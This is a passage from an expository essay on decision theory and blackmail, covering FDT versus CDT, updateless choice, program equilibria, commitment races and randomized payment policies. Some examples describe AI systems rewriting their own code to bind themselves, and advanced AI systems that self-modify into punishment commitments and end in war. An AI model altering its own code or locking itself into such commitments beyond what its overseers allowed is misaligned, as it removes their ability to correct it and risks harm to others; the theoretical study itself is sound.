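A CDT agent reasons that the termites are either there or not, and that paying would only cost it another $1,000. An FDT agent also refuses. If its procedure gave a different answer, that would change when the predictor sends the letter, but it would not change whether the house has termites. If t is the probability of termites, the average losses are:

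- for a policy of paying, $1,000,000 × t + $1,000 × (1 − t);
- for a policy of refusing, $1,000,000 × t.

With a 1 per cent chance of termites, a payer loses $10,990 on average and a refuser loses $10,000. Out of 100 payers, 99 would receive the letter and send $1,000 for nothing. Out of 100 refusers, one would receive it and have termites, but the letter would not have put them there. (*Cheating Death in Damascus*, a philosophy paper that also defends FDT, makes the same comparison but charges a payer $1,000 even when no letter comes, which slightly exaggerates the difference.)

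*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) gives an earlier version with higher stakes. An AI system that trades shares estimates a 0.4 per cent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and an honest researcher who can predict the system's behaviour asks it for $100 million on similar terms. A policy of refusing loses $0.6 million on average, while a policy of paying loses $100.2 million. Anyone who can predict an agent that pays can charge it for good news, even without the power to harm it.

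| Case | CDT agent | EDT agent | FDT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Blackmail | Pays | Pays | Refuses, if misreadings are rare enough |
| XOR Blackmail | Refuses | Pays | Refuses |

### Choosing the policy before the letter arrives

In both cases the refuser follows the policy that would have looked best before any letter came. Decision theorists call this updateless choice. Soares and Fallenstein describe it as a search over policies, which are ways of matching observations to actions. Before taking any observation into account, the agent works out which policy has the best expected result. When it then observes something, it takes the action that policy specifies.

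The trustees' best policy against a landowner who reads them accurately is to refuse committed threats, so they refuse if a letter comes. The same policy can still include paying a landowner who has a genuine timber buyer. But they don't treat the arrival of a threat as a reason to reconsider the policy.

Soares and Fallenstein, who trace the idea partly to Gauthier, argue that an agent gives up nothing by choosing this way. When doing whatever looks best after each observation is the better policy, the agent can choose it, whereas an ordinary agent can follow no other policy. An EDT agent that chose its policy before the termite letter arrived would refuse to pay, because refusing has the better average result at that point.

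A CDT agent can get some of the same benefit by committing early. If it expects a blackmailer to inspect its code next week, it will rewrite itself today to refuse, because the change will affect what she finds. Soares and Fallenstein use a case called Retro Blackmail to show where this stops working. A researcher already has a copy of an AI system's original code. He can release a computer virus that will cost him and the system $150 million each unless the system pays him $100 million, and he will release it only if he is confident of payment. The system has a chance to rewrite itself before he decides.

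A CDT agent would turn down the chance to rewrite itself, reasoning that the change can't affect a copy the researcher already has. If he studies the copy and expects payment, he will release the virus anyway, and the agent will then want to be free to pay. Since paying would save it $50 million, it might spend as much as $49 million to prevent the change. An FDT agent treats its decision about rewriting as the same decision the researcher predicts from the copy. It would rewrite itself, and the researcher would foresee this from the copy.

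For a transparent agent, then, it matters when others got their information. Someone with an old version of a program may base a threat on that version, and a CDT agent would see no point in changing itself to discourage them. (Two updateless agents that threaten each other raise a separate problem.)

### Whether refusers do better

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, describes in *On Functional Decision Theory* someone who can escape ruin by making a single payment of $1 to a blackmailer. The blackmailer is very good at predicting people but not infallible, so even an FDT agent could end up in this position. The victim is certain that nothing similar will happen again. According to FDT, the victim should still refuse, because people who refuse are less likely to receive such demands. Schwarz calls this recommendation insane, because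 the demand has already come and the victim can no longer avoid being blackmailed.

He admits this isn't much of an objection. He thinks it would be insane to refuse, while Yudkowsky and Soares think it would be irrational to pay, and neither side can prove its view from premises the other accepts.

Yudkowsky and Soares try to resolve this by comparing results, since FDT agents tend to end up richer. Schwarz replies that the comparison depends on how one measures success. Suppose that 10,000 payers and 10,000 refusers each meet the blackmailer from Mechanical Blackmail, who mistakes a refuser for a payer 0.09 per cent of the time.

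| | 10,000 payers | 10,000 refusers |
|---|---|---|
| Number who receive the letter | 10,000 | 9 |
| Loss for each person who receives it | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Total loss | $10 million | $9 million |
| Average loss across the whole group | $1,000 | $900 |

Refusers do better than payers as a group, but a thousand times worse among those who receive the letter. Schwarz thinks a decision theory is better judged by how well its followers do in a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about, and payers do better on that test. He accepts that an engineer choosing how to build an agent would want to know the average across the whole group.

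Even for the engineer, the answer depends on which problems the agent will face. In Schwarz's *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, a demon offers the usual two boxes but fills the opaque one only for people who would take both boxes in the *original* problem. Everyone takes both boxes in this version, so people who had committed themselves to taking one box in the original get $1,000, and everyone else gets $1,001,000.

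Yudkowsky and Soares would call this problem unfair, because the payoff depends on what the agent would do in a different problem. They claim only that FDT seems to do at least as well as its rivals in fair problems, where the agent has accurate beliefs and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in that problem. They concede that they can't define fairness precisely. Schwarz objects that they have tailored the notion to suit FDT. In his view, the demon in the original problem also rewards people for a disposition.

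For threats, this depends largely on which kinds of threateners exist. A reader who replied to Schwarz argued that people constantly meet others who judge their character and offer or withhold trust accordingly, but rarely meet demons who punish them for being trustworthy. Similarly, a landowner has an ordinary motive to leave refusers alone, since he avoids losing 20. A landowner who sought out refusers to punish them would need a reason to accept that loss. If many landowners had such a reason, the engineer would do better to build an agent that pays.

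### Supposing that a function gives a different answer

Schwarz also questions whether FDT gives definite recommendations. Suppose an agent's procedure will respond to the letter by refusing. To evaluate paying, the agent has to ask what would happen if the same procedure produced a different output from the same input. But the procedure is a mathematical function, so that is mathematically impossible.

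Mathematicians reason from impossible assumptions, usually to show that they lead to a contradiction. But in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction, so the assumption that FDT recommends paying would imply both that the blackmailer sends the letter and that she does not. FDT needs another way of reasoning about impossible cases, and nobody has worked one out. Yudkowsky and Soares call a closely related task, learning from evidence which things depend on a procedure's output, perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. *Cheating Death in Damascus* also concedes that the theory needs a better account of such suppositions to succeed.

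Schwarz asks why not use an ordinary supposition, such as "I am the kind of agent who pays". That supposition is possible, since some agents do pay, but it can let irrelevant correlations back in. If a gene made people more likely both to pay blackmailers and to fall ill, learning that you are the kind who pays would be bad news about your health, although refusing would not remove the gene.

Critics of FDT raised this objection again in 2026. A blackmailer almost always has only a rough model of her target, which is a different function from the target's own. The critics think there is no fact about what the model would output if the target's function gave an answer it cannot give. If they are right, FDT gives no verdict in almost all realistic cases of blackmail, including those where its supporters are sure it recommends refusing.

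Some people think the fault lies in how theorists describe the problems. A correspondent quoted in MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) suggested that game theorists' usual methods would give the right answers once someone specified the predictor in enough detail. On this view, FDT is a way of describing games that contain good predictors.

A "pragmatic" version of FDT, proposed during the 2026 debate, goes in this direction and avoids impossible suppositions. The agent starts with the choice CDT recommends, then looks for evidence that something else in the world, such as a threatener's model of the agent, gives the same outputs as its own decision process. It can compare code, try many inputs to see whether the results ever differ, or check the predictor's record. It departs from CDT only if it expects to gain by doing so, after allowing for the chance that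 the match isn't real.

Let r be the probability that the landowner's prediction tracks the trust's policy, and assume that otherwise the landowner will threaten the trust regardless. A policy of paying gives −10. A policy of refusing gives 0 if the prediction tracks the policy and −100 if it doesn't, so refusing is better when (1 − r) × 100 is less than 10, or when r is above 90 per cent. A target therefore needs a threatener who has evidence about its policy, and it also needs evidence that the threatener's prediction tracks that policy.

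### An agent with enough pride

Schwarz suggests protecting agents from blackmail by changing what they care about. In his example, Stormy knows of an indiscretion by Donald and considers demanding hush money. If Donald cared only about his losses from the scandal, he would pay, and Stormy would expect him to. But if he were proud enough to prefer ruining them both to giving in, refusing would best satisfy his preferences, so he could follow CDT and still refuse. Stormy would then have no reason to approach him.

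In the running example, the trustees would have to dislike giving in by more than 90, the difference between the harm and the payment. With a dislike of 95, paying would be worth −105 to them and refusing −100. The target in Mechanical Blackmail would need pride worth more than $999,000. Trustees with this pride would still be willing to pay for a firebreak, as they would under a policy of refusal.

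Pruss (2015), in *Blackmail, promises and self-punishment*, explains why a change in an agent's values might last longer than a resolution. An agent that has only adopted a policy of refusing will want to drop it when a threat arrives. Pruss imagines an agent that can lower the value it places on any outcome but can never raise it. It might make giving in worse for itself by solemnly promising not to negotiate, or by building a robot that will hurt it if it gives in. When a threat then arrives, the agent would like to remove this penalty, but it can't. It could get itself to give in by adding an even larger penalty for refusing, but that would only make it worse off.

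People seem to have something like this already. They take revenge largely because they expect to enjoy it, not because they have calculated that it will deter anyone. An attacker can't count on them to reconsider after the damage is done. Schwarz thinks evolution may have protected people from blackmail in this way, without giving them a different decision theory.

Pride has to be the right size, though. Trustees whose dislike of giving in is 95 would refuse when the harm is 100 but pay when it is 200, so a landowner who could predict this would look for something worse to threaten. Trustees with unlimited pride would refuse whatever the harm, even if the landowner predicted them too poorly to be deterred by their refusal. An FDT agent would consider the landowner's accuracy and might pay. A designer could try to make the trustees' pride vary in the same way, but would then have to do the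 calculation that the FDT agent does for itself.

### The losing branch of a good policy

Participants in the 2026 debate often discussed Bomb, a case devised by the philosopher William MacAskill. An agent must take one of two boxes. Taking the right-hand box costs $100. Taking the left-hand box is free, but a predictor has put a bomb in it if she expected the agent to take the right-hand one. She makes a mistake only once in a trillion trillion cases. She has left a note saying she predicted that the agent would take the right-hand box, so the bomb is in the left-hand one. She is long dead, and the agent is alone in the universe, so nobody else will ever learn what the agent does.

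According to FDT, the agent should take the left-hand box and die. An agent that would do so almost always saves $100, because it almost never finds a bomb there. The critics consider FDT's recommendation enough to refute the theory, because the agent knows where the bomb is and gains nothing by setting it off.

One reply turns the story into a ransomware attack in which a company must pay $100 or lose its data. An extortionist whose demand is refused has wasted effort and risked arrest, so the extortionist attacks only after predicting that the company will pay. Paying stands for taking the right-hand box, refusing for taking the left, and the attack for the bomb. A company that refuses will be attacked once in a trillion trillion cases. On average, refusing is cheaper than paying $100 unless the data are worth more than 10²⁶ dollars.

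The company that is attacked has followed a very good policy and is in the case where that policy loses. The reply concludes that critics of FDT judge the agent's choice in that case, while defenders judge the whole policy, and that the meaning of "rational" does not settle which they should judge. The ransomware version adds one thing to Bomb, a loss for the extortionist when the company refuses. This gives the extortionist a reason to leave refusers alone, whereas the predictor in Bomb has no motive. The ransomware version therefore supports refusing threats better than it supports taking the left-hand box.

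Another reply gives up the claim that walking into the bomb is a rational decision. Both sides agree that someone who expected blackmail would benefit from binding themselves to refuse. People could therefore commit now to act in every future situation as they would have wanted to bind themselves to act. Anyone who managed this would behave much as FDT recommends, without believing that their choice could alter the past. Decision theory would still cover which choices are rational, and a separate theory of commitment would cover which choices an agent should bind itself to in advance.

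Schwarz is sympathetic to the view that ideally rational agents need the ability to bind themselves. He argues that when the time comes, a bound agent simply carries out its earlier plan and no longer decides anything. On this account, a rational agent might refuse the blackmailer even though it could not rationally *decide* to refuse.

A commitment this general brings back the toxin puzzle, since a person may make it sincerely and then be unable to keep it with the bomb in front of them. A designer can write the rule into a program that can't change it. But the program would still have to work out what it would have been good to commit to. That requires a view of how a threatener's prediction depends on the program's policy, so the problem of rough models remains. The commitment may also come too late if the threatener holds an older copy of the agent, although few people so far have been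 modeled closely enough for this to matter.

### Why the disagreement matters to a threatener

Both sides agree that an agent is better off being disposed to refuse if threateners can read it accurately enough and respond to what they read. Yudkowsky and Soares would have the agent follow FDT, Schwarz would give it pride, and a CDT agent that saw the threat coming would pay someone to bind it to refusing. Both sides also agree that once a committed threat has arrived, refusing leaves the target worse off than paying. They disagree about whether an unbound agent that cares only about those losses would be rational to refuse at that point.

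The landowner needs to know only what the trustees will do, not who is right, because a refusal leaves it at −20 whether they refuse from principle, pride or lack of any choice. But their reasons affect how long the refusal will last. If the trustees refuse only because they believe in FDT, the landowner could send them Schwarz's criticisms along with its demand, and they would pay if the criticisms persuaded them.

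Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an FDT agent would not want to change its mind in this way. It would reason that a procedure that switched to CDT whenever a letter arrived would attract more letters, so it would not switch. But a CDT agent that has resolved to refuse will see reason to abandon the resolution when the letter arrives, because CDT then recommends giving in. To keep refusing, it needs a bond or a source of pride that it can't remove.

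An FDT agent has a different weakness, because it pays if it believes the threatener is a poor enough reader of its program. A landowner who had studied the trust's program closely might therefore pretend to have written to every trust in the county. To guard against this, the trust would need a policy that covers threateners who only pretend to be careless, and a way to tell them from those who really are.

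## What happens when the threatener can commit too

So far, the landowner has usually read the trust's policy and adjusted to it. But the landowner can also publish a policy that never changes. It might bind itself to threaten every trust and to fell the wood after any refusal, whatever the trust's deed says. A trust that reads this commitment does better to give way, just as the landowner did better to back down when it read the deed.

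### Programs that read each other

Program games let both sides commit. In the version in *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), the players submit programs to a computer, which runs them. The idea relies on John von Neumann's point from the 1940s that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. A program equilibrium is a set of programs, one for each player, in which no player could do better by submitting a different program while the others kept theirs.

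Tennenholtz's first example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player submits a program that cooperates if the other player's program is identical to it, and otherwise defects. Both then cooperate. A player who submitted anything else would face defection and end up worse off, so the pair is an equilibrium. (*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) traces the idea of submitting programs instead of choosing actions back to work by McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988.)

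The programs read each other, but their owners do not. Each owner has to choose a program before seeing the other's. In the case of the wood, the landowner's program decides whether to make a committed threat or stay quiet, and the trust's program decides whether to pay or refuse if a threat comes. Bluffing would be pointless, because the trust's program could see the bluff in the code. Consider two programs for each side:

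- **Always Threaten** makes a committed threat, whatever the trust's program is.
- **Threaten Payers** works out whether the trust's program would pay it. It makes a committed threat if so and otherwise stays quiet.
- **Never Pay** refuses, whatever the landowner's program is.
- **Pay the Stubborn** pays if the landowner's program is Always Threaten and otherwise refuses.

The table gives the landowner's payoff and then the trust's.

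| | Never Pay | Pay the Stubborn |
|---|---|---|
| Always Threaten | (−20, −100) | (10, −10) |
| Threaten Payers | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

Threaten Payers and Never Pay form an equilibrium in which nobody makes a threat. Never Pay refuses every demand, so switching to another program would give the landowner 0 if that program made no threat and −20 if it did. The trust gets 0, which is the most it can get in this game.

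Always Threaten and Pay the Stubborn also form an equilibrium, in which the trust pays 10. The landowner can't get more than 10, and the trust would lose 100 if it submitted a program that refused.

If the landowner submits Always Threaten and the trust submits Never Pay, they get the worst result in the table. Each program has full information about the other but doesn't use it. Either side would have done better with a different program, so this pair isn't an equilibrium. But each side's choice would have been a good one if the other had submitted a program that gave way.

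These are the same payoffs as in the simpler game where the landowner chooses whether to threaten and the trust chooses whether to pay, except that the players now choose programs instead of actions. A theorem in the paper by Duclaux and colleagues explains why the bad result survives. If a pair of definite actions is a Nash equilibrium of the original game, then two programs that ignore each other and always take those actions are a program equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, transparency helps by adding a cooperative equilibrium to a game whose only equilibrium was mutual defection. The threat game already had an equilibrium without threats and one with payment, and transparency removes neither.

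### How much the trust might pay

Tennenholtz's main result is a folk theorem, game theorists' term for a result showing that a very wide range of outcomes can be equilibria. Under this theorem, programs can produce a pair of payoffs in equilibrium exactly when some choice of policies, possibly random ones, leads to those payoffs and each player gets at least its "threat point". A player's threat point is the lowest payoff the other player can hold it to if the first player responds as well as possible.

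The trust can hold the landowner's payoff to 0 by always refusing to pay, since the landowner's best response is to make no threat. The landowner can hold the trust's payoff to −10 by always making a committed threat, since the trust's best response is to pay. Any average payment from 0 to 10 gives the landowner at least 0 and the trust at least −10.

Suppose the average payment is 4. The landowner's program threatens with probability 0.4 if the trust has submitted the expected program, and always threatens otherwise. The trust's program pays if the landowner has submitted the expected program, and refuses otherwise. A landowner that submitted something else would get at most 0 instead of 4, and a trust that did so would lose at least 10 instead of 4. The same construction works for 1, 7 or any other number in the range, so the two sides can't tell which payment to expect by reading each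 other's programs.

Some of the equilibria are also wasteful. If the landowner threatens one time in ten and the trust pays nine times in ten, the landowner gets 0.7 on average and the trust loses 1.9. Suitable programs can sustain these payoffs because both are above the threat points. But the landowner fells the wood one time in a hundred, and both sides would prefer a regular payment of 1.

The range stops at 10 only because the demand is fixed. If the landowner could choose the demand, it could hold the trust's payoff down to −100, and payments from 0 to 100 could be equilibria. If the trust cared a hundred times as much and had enough to give, the range would extend to 10,000. Transparency therefore leaves a wider range of possible payments for an agent that cares more.

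Comparing texts is a fragile way for programs to recognise each other, because a single extra space makes otherwise identical programs count as different. Each program can instead simulate the other, with a small chance of acting without a simulation so that the process eventually ends. According to *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, programs of this kind can't reach all the equilibria in Tennenholtz's theorem. But this restriction doesn't protect the trust, because a landowner's program that always threatens and a trust's program that always pays are in equilibrium without simulating anything.

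### The baron and the countess

*The Blackmail Equation*, an essay based on a model that Yudkowsky presented at a workshop, tries to identify what puts a blackmailer in the stronger position. Baron Chastity has had an affair with the Countess of Rectitude and can reveal it. Revealing it would leave each of them 100 worse off, and a payment would move 10 from her to him. The baron can choose among four tactics.

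| Baron's tactic | If she pays | If she doesn't pay | Her best response | Result (baron, countess) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | Stays silent | Reveals | Pay | (10, −10) |
| Not-a-word | Stays silent | Stays silent | Don't pay | (0, 0) |
| Blabbermouth | Reveals | Reveals | Don't pay | (−100, −100) |
| Anti-blackmail | Reveals | Stays silent | Don't pay | (0, 0) |

For each tactic, the baron predicts how the countess would respond if she knew he had chosen it. By this reasoning, blackmail is his best tactic. As in Schelling's examples, the threatener's own loss makes no difference.

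The essay then turns the two characters into programs that have exchanged source code. The baron's program checks whether the countess would treat his behaviour as fixed. If she would, it tests each tactic against her program and picks the one that gives him the best outcome. Her program runs his to find out which tactic he has chosen, then picks her best response. The essay calls the baron's position a "superior epistemic vantage". Two agents can't both have this vantage over each other, because each would have to adjust their tactic to the other's response while correctly treating the other's tactic as fixed.

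The countess's program, not the payoffs, puts the baron in this position, because it takes his tactic as given and looks for the best response. If it took her own refusal as given, his check would fail and he would have no reason to choose blackmail. In another example from the essay, her brother, the Archduke of Respectability, announces that he will shoot the baron if the baron blackmails her or reveals the affair. This works if the archduke holds the superior position over the baron, but the model doesn't explain why either man would hold it.

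Readers of the essay disagreed about whether timing decides who wins. One argued, much as Schelling had, that whoever commits first and makes it known wins. Another replied that no program commits first, since a program's code already determines what it will do in every situation. On this view, the countess and the baron may both have been committed all along, she to refusing and he to blackmail.

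### Expecting the other side to have foreseen it

Philosophers had met the same difficulty in the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. Game theorists often assume that a rational player expects a rational opponent to have foreseen the player's choice. The philosopher Edward McClennen argued that this assumption would justify the ridiculous rule of choosing as if one moved first and the opponent then responded. If both drivers followed this rule, each would drive straight on, expecting the other to foresee this and swerve, and they would crash.

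Gibbard (1992), in *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies*, agreed that the rule is ridiculous but denied that it follows from the assumption. A driver who trusts both sides' reasoning can accept "If I am going to drive straight on, he expects me to" but not "If I *were* to drive straight on, he would have expected me to." If swerving turns out to be the rational choice, the opponent has foreseen it, and driving straight on would surprise him.

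Gibbard draws a comparison with someone who is never wrong at arithmetic. She has won prizes of $58 and $67, and can collect them only by ticking the correct total on a list. Before adding them up, she can reasonably think that if she concludes the total is $130, then it is $130. But she would be foolish to tick $130 just because it's the largest number on the list, since ticking it doesn't change the sum.

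A trust that refuses because "the landowner would have foreseen it" relies on the kind of thought Gibbard rejects. Under functional decision theory, the thought is sound when the landowner's prediction depends on the trust's decision procedure. But the landowner can reason the same way about the trust, and conclude that the trust would have foreseen a committed threat and prepared to pay. If both act on this reasoning, each is wrong about the other and the landowner cuts down the wood.

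Gibbard also shows that an agent can read a program without being able to predict what it will do. In ampeh, a game played by girls in Ghana, two players jump and land on one foot. One tries to land on the same foot as the other, who tries to avoid a match. If two robots play without any random device and each can read the other's program, they can't both predict each other in time, because both would then win, which is impossible. At least one of them must be too slow to use what it reads.

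A player who predicts their opponent's move wins in ampeh, but a driver in Chicken who correctly predicts that the other will go straight has to swerve to avoid a crash. The advantage in Chicken goes to the driver who is easy to predict and doesn't look at the other car.

### Commitment races

This gives each side a motive to commit before it looks at what the other has done. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and so don't care whether someone's past bad behaviour created their present options. Such agents are both "bullies" and "cowards". They threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and they give in to credible threats unless they worry enough about their reputation. Each therefore gains if it commits first and the other learns of this before deciding.

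An agent can get the advantage of committing first even when its opponent decides earlier. Suppose the landowner will bind itself on Friday. If the trust works this out on Monday and decides to pay, the landowner has won, although the trust decided four days earlier. Thinking about an opponent can therefore put an agent in the weaker position. Agents would do better collectively if they all learned more before committing, but each has a reason to commit while it knows very little.

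Commitments made this early may clash even if both sides mean well. Kokotajlo imagines two advanced AI systems that think briefly about game theory and then alter themselves to resist and heavily punish bullying. One counts any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solution, a different formula for dividing gains fairly. When they meet many years later, each sees bullying in what the other considers a reasonable request, and their commitments lock them into a war neither wanted.

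Kokotajlo argues that although people seldom make devastating threats, the same may not be true of future AI systems, because software can commit itself by changing its code and can prove this to anyone who reads the code. A friend of Kokotajlo's, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and was lucky that she couldn't bind herself to do it. Kokotajlo isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem but thinks the stakes justify much more work on them.

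Updateless choice seems at first to remove the need to commit quickly. An updateless agent can wait until a threat arrives and then ask what it would have been good to commit to beforehand. It can therefore avoid commitments that are bad only because it made them too hastily to consider some obvious possibility.

But if the landowner is updateless too, each side's best policy depends on whether the other's policy will respond to it. The trust doesn't want its refusal to depend on what the landowner has committed to, and the landowner doesn't want its threat to depend on whether the trust refuses, because the other side could exploit that dependence. If neither lets its choice depend on the other's, they are in effect playing Chicken. Each will be stubborn if it starts out believing that the other is likely enough to give way, and nothing ensures that they start with the same beliefs.

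Defenders of updateless choice reply that their agent never needs to avoid information, because it can learn anything and still follow its policy. Critics accept this but think it leaves the hard part, deciding in advance which facts the policy will respond to. If the trust's policy responds to the landowner's commitment, the landowner has a reason to make one, but if it doesn't, the trust can't avoid a collision with a landowner who has already committed. The trust also can't look at everything first and then decide what to ignore, because that decision would depend on what it had seen.

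*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) gives an example of this between programs that can read each other perfectly. Two people have their AI assistants arrange a meeting, which happens only if both assistants name the same time slot. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If they don't meet, each gets 0.

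Suppose each person thinks the other has probably submitted a program that asks for its owner's favourite slot but gives way to a program that always insists. This would be a sensible program to submit, since it exploits pushovers and avoids deadlock with stubborn opponents. The best program to submit against it is one that always insists. So both people submit programs that always insist, one names slot 1, the other names slot 2, and they never meet. Both were reasoning well from their beliefs about the other, and by the time the programs could read each other, it was too late to change them. (DiGiovanni and colleagues go on to study programs that renegotiate after such a clash, which is a kind of safe Pareto improvement.)

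Even much more intelligent agents might not find a way out, because the problem becomes harder as the agents improve. Improving a Go program makes it more likely to beat a human, but not a copy of itself. Similarly, smarter agents would be better at coordinating, but also better at getting slightly more than their share.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025; ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) originally argued that an agent could easily resist an opponent's influence by committing before simulating that opponent. Within days, the author reported a potentially fatal flaw in this argument, and now claims only that the proposed method could stop a small overlap between two sides' commitments from growing into a disaster. Another proposal is a compulsory waiting period in which each side can see the other's commitment and withdraw its own. However,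 both sides would have to accept the delay, and a side that expected the other to withdraw would have a reason to keep its own commitment.

### Refusing stones

A landowner that submits Always Threaten will threaten whatever the trust does. *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* calls such a player a stone and recommends treating a stone with "Threat" written on it like any other threatener, because if targets give in to stones, threateners will turn themselves into stones. A target that refuses ordinary threats would therefore refuse the stone's too, though the essay's own policy is to give in some of the time, but too rarely for the threat to be profitable. The landowner would gain 10 from being stubborn if the trust used Pay the Stubborn, and lose 20 if it used Never Pay.

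Organisations already do something like this. *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"* quotes a passage explaining that a firm may use a debt-collecting agency partly because the agency can't hear the debtors' pleas. A commenter on the essay about stones gives the example of customer service staff whose employer gives them no power to settle a complaint and who never pass one on to a manager.

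One commenter objects that drivers swerve for boulders, which gives threateners a reason to look like boulders, or like animals too simple to reason about anyone's policy. The essay's author replies that a driver should swerve only for natural boulders, not for someone who became a boulder because they expected somebody to swerve, even if that person never thought about this particular driver.

The driver then needs to know where the boulder came from. In *Game theory of “Nuclear Prisoner’s Dilemma”*, an online discussion, one participant works out what to do when there is no evidence either way. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma with a third option that leaves both players at −100. An extortionist defects if the other player cooperates and uses the third option otherwise. Giving in to an extortionist is worth 2, and mutual cooperation is worth 10.

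Suppose a proportion x of opponents are extortionists by nature, perhaps because of some odd evolutionary or learning process. The others can predict the target and will become extortionists only if it gives in. Refusing is then better if

−100x + 10(1 − x) > 2, which rearranges to x < 8/110, or about 7.3 per cent.

The participant doubts that natural extortionists would be that common. In the running example, the trust loses 100x on average if it refuses. If it gives in, it loses 10 every time, because every landowner would then become stubborn. The trust should therefore refuse if x is below its critical risk, which is 10 per cent, or 0.1 per cent if it cares a hundred times as much about the wood.

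Another participant asks which extortionists count as natural. Suppose a landowner has dealt with trusts that nearly all pay, and has learned to threaten every trust without considering how each one decides. If 5 per cent of trusts refuse, the landowner still earns an average of 9.5 − 1 = 8.5 per threat. No single trust could have kept the landowner from becoming stubborn by refusing, so for any one trust the landowner belongs in x. But the landowner is stubborn only because trusts in general pay, so under the essay's rule the trust should refuse. The rule would protect trusts as a group if enough of them followed it in time, while the calculation protects the individual trust.

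### What might break the symmetry

A commenter on *how to give in to threats without incentivizing them* points out that the target and the threatener seem to face the same problem of whether to let their strategy depend on the other's. The commenter adds that some differences between them might favour an outcome without threats, while others might favour the threatener.

Carrying out a threat harms the threatener, which should discourage stubbornness, but a collision usually harms the target more. By the break-even formula, the landowner needs to be only two-thirds sure that the trust will give way, while the trust needs to be 90 per cent sure that the landowner will respond to its refusal. They would need the same confidence only if the landowner stood to lose 90 instead of 20 by felling the wood.

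Refusing has the advantage of being passive. Schelling compared a driver who blocks a road with a parked car, leaving the other driver to decide whether to collide, to one who threatens to ram a car already in the way. Similarly, the trust only has to do nothing, while the landowner has to fell trees. A landowner that has handed the job to a program avoids much of this disadvantage, because it has no decision left to make after the refusal.

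Targets also have a shared interest in refusing, since every refusal makes threats less profitable. They could support a law that punishes anyone who pays. Schelling thought a sufficiently severe and certain penalty for paying blackmail could protect potential victims. In the running example, the penalty would have to exceed 90, just as the trustees' dislike of giving in would. Trusts that agreed on such a penalty would be easier to believe than trusts that only promised to refuse.

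A threatener with many victims has a similar interest in carrying out its threats. In a passage that opens the discussion of the Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma, Yudkowsky argues that nobody has a reason to threaten a rock, because a rock won't respond, so agents can protect themselves by responding to threats no more than a rock would. The participant who started the discussion answers that an extortionist might occasionally punish such an agent to keep its other victims convinced that surrender is their best option. Felling one refuser's wood costs the landowner 20, and each payer is worth 10, so the landowner does better to fell the wood if sparing the refuser would lead more than two payers to stop paying.

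Reputation therefore gives both sides a reason not to back down. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that carrying out a threat makes later threats more credible and can win respect in settings such as the mafia or a school playground. According to the essay, the effect on a threatener's reputation is probably bad in most cases, but this is far from clear. Kokotajlo doubts that reputation would restrain very powerful AI systems, partly because they may not believe there are other powerful agents who would bully them if they showed weakness.

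Which kinds of agent survive might also matter. A participant in the discussion of rocks argues that a "prudent extorter", which threatens only those who will give in, does better than one that threatens everybody, because it avoids conflict with rocks. This is true if payers will pay anyone. But if they pay only stubborn threateners, a landowner using Threaten Payers earns nothing, while one using Always Threaten profits as long as fewer than a third of trusts refuse.

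Selection acts on the trusts as well. In each meeting with a stubborn landowner, a refuser loses 100 and a payer loses 10, so refusers would die out faster as long as stubborn landowners were common. If more than a third of trusts still refused, stubborn landowners would lose money and gradually disappear. Refusers and payers would then do equally well, because nobody would threaten either. Payers could become more common by chance until fewer than a third of trusts refused, and threats would be profitable again.

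## Giving in with a fixed probability

A trust can decide in advance to pay some of the time and let a random draw settle each case. The landowner breaks even when the trust pays two times out of three, so if the trust pays slightly less often, the landowner can expect to lose by threatening it.

Suppose the trust pays 66 per cent of the time. A committed threat is then worth 0.66 × 10 − 0.34 × 20 = −0.2 to the landowner, who would do better not to make one. If the landowner misreads the trust, or threatens everyone regardless, the trust loses 0.66 × 10 + 0.34 × 100 = 40.6 on average, compared with 100 if it always refused.

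The trust has to set a separate rate of paying for each size of demand. If it paid 66 per cent of the time whatever the landowner asked for, the landowner could ask for 40 and expect to gain 0.66 × 40 − 0.34 × 20 = 19.6. The highest safe rate for a demand of 40 is 1/3.

The safe rate also depends on what the landowner loses by felling the wood. The table keeps the demand at 10 and the harm at 100.

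| Landowner's cost of felling | Highest safe rate of paying | Trust's average loss at that rate, if threatened |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 90% | 19 |
| 20 | 67% | 40 |
| 2 | 17% | 85 |
| 0.2 | 2% | 98 |
| 0 | 0% | 100 |

When the landowner loses nothing by felling, any chance of payment makes a threat worthwhile, so the trust has to refuse every time. A ransomware group that already holds a hospital's files loses very little by publishing them, so a hospital following this policy would almost always have to refuse.

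The harm h does not affect the safe rate, so a trust that cared a hundred times as much about the wood could still pay 66 per cent of the time. If threatened, it would lose about 3,407 on average, compared with 10,000 if it always refused and 10 if it always paid. By the earlier misreading calculation, paying 66 per cent of the time beats always paying if there is less than about a 20 per cent chance that the landowner mistakes the trust for one that always pays, or 0.3 per cent for the trust that cares more. The thresholds for a trust that always refuses were 9 per cent and 0.1 per cent.

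But a rate this close to the break-even point leaves little room for error. A landowner who mistakes a rate of 66 per cent for 68 expects to gain 0.4 and sends the letter. If the trust paid only half the time, a small misjudgement wouldn't matter, because the landowner would lose 5 on average by making a threat. However, the trust would lose an average of 55 each time a threat came.

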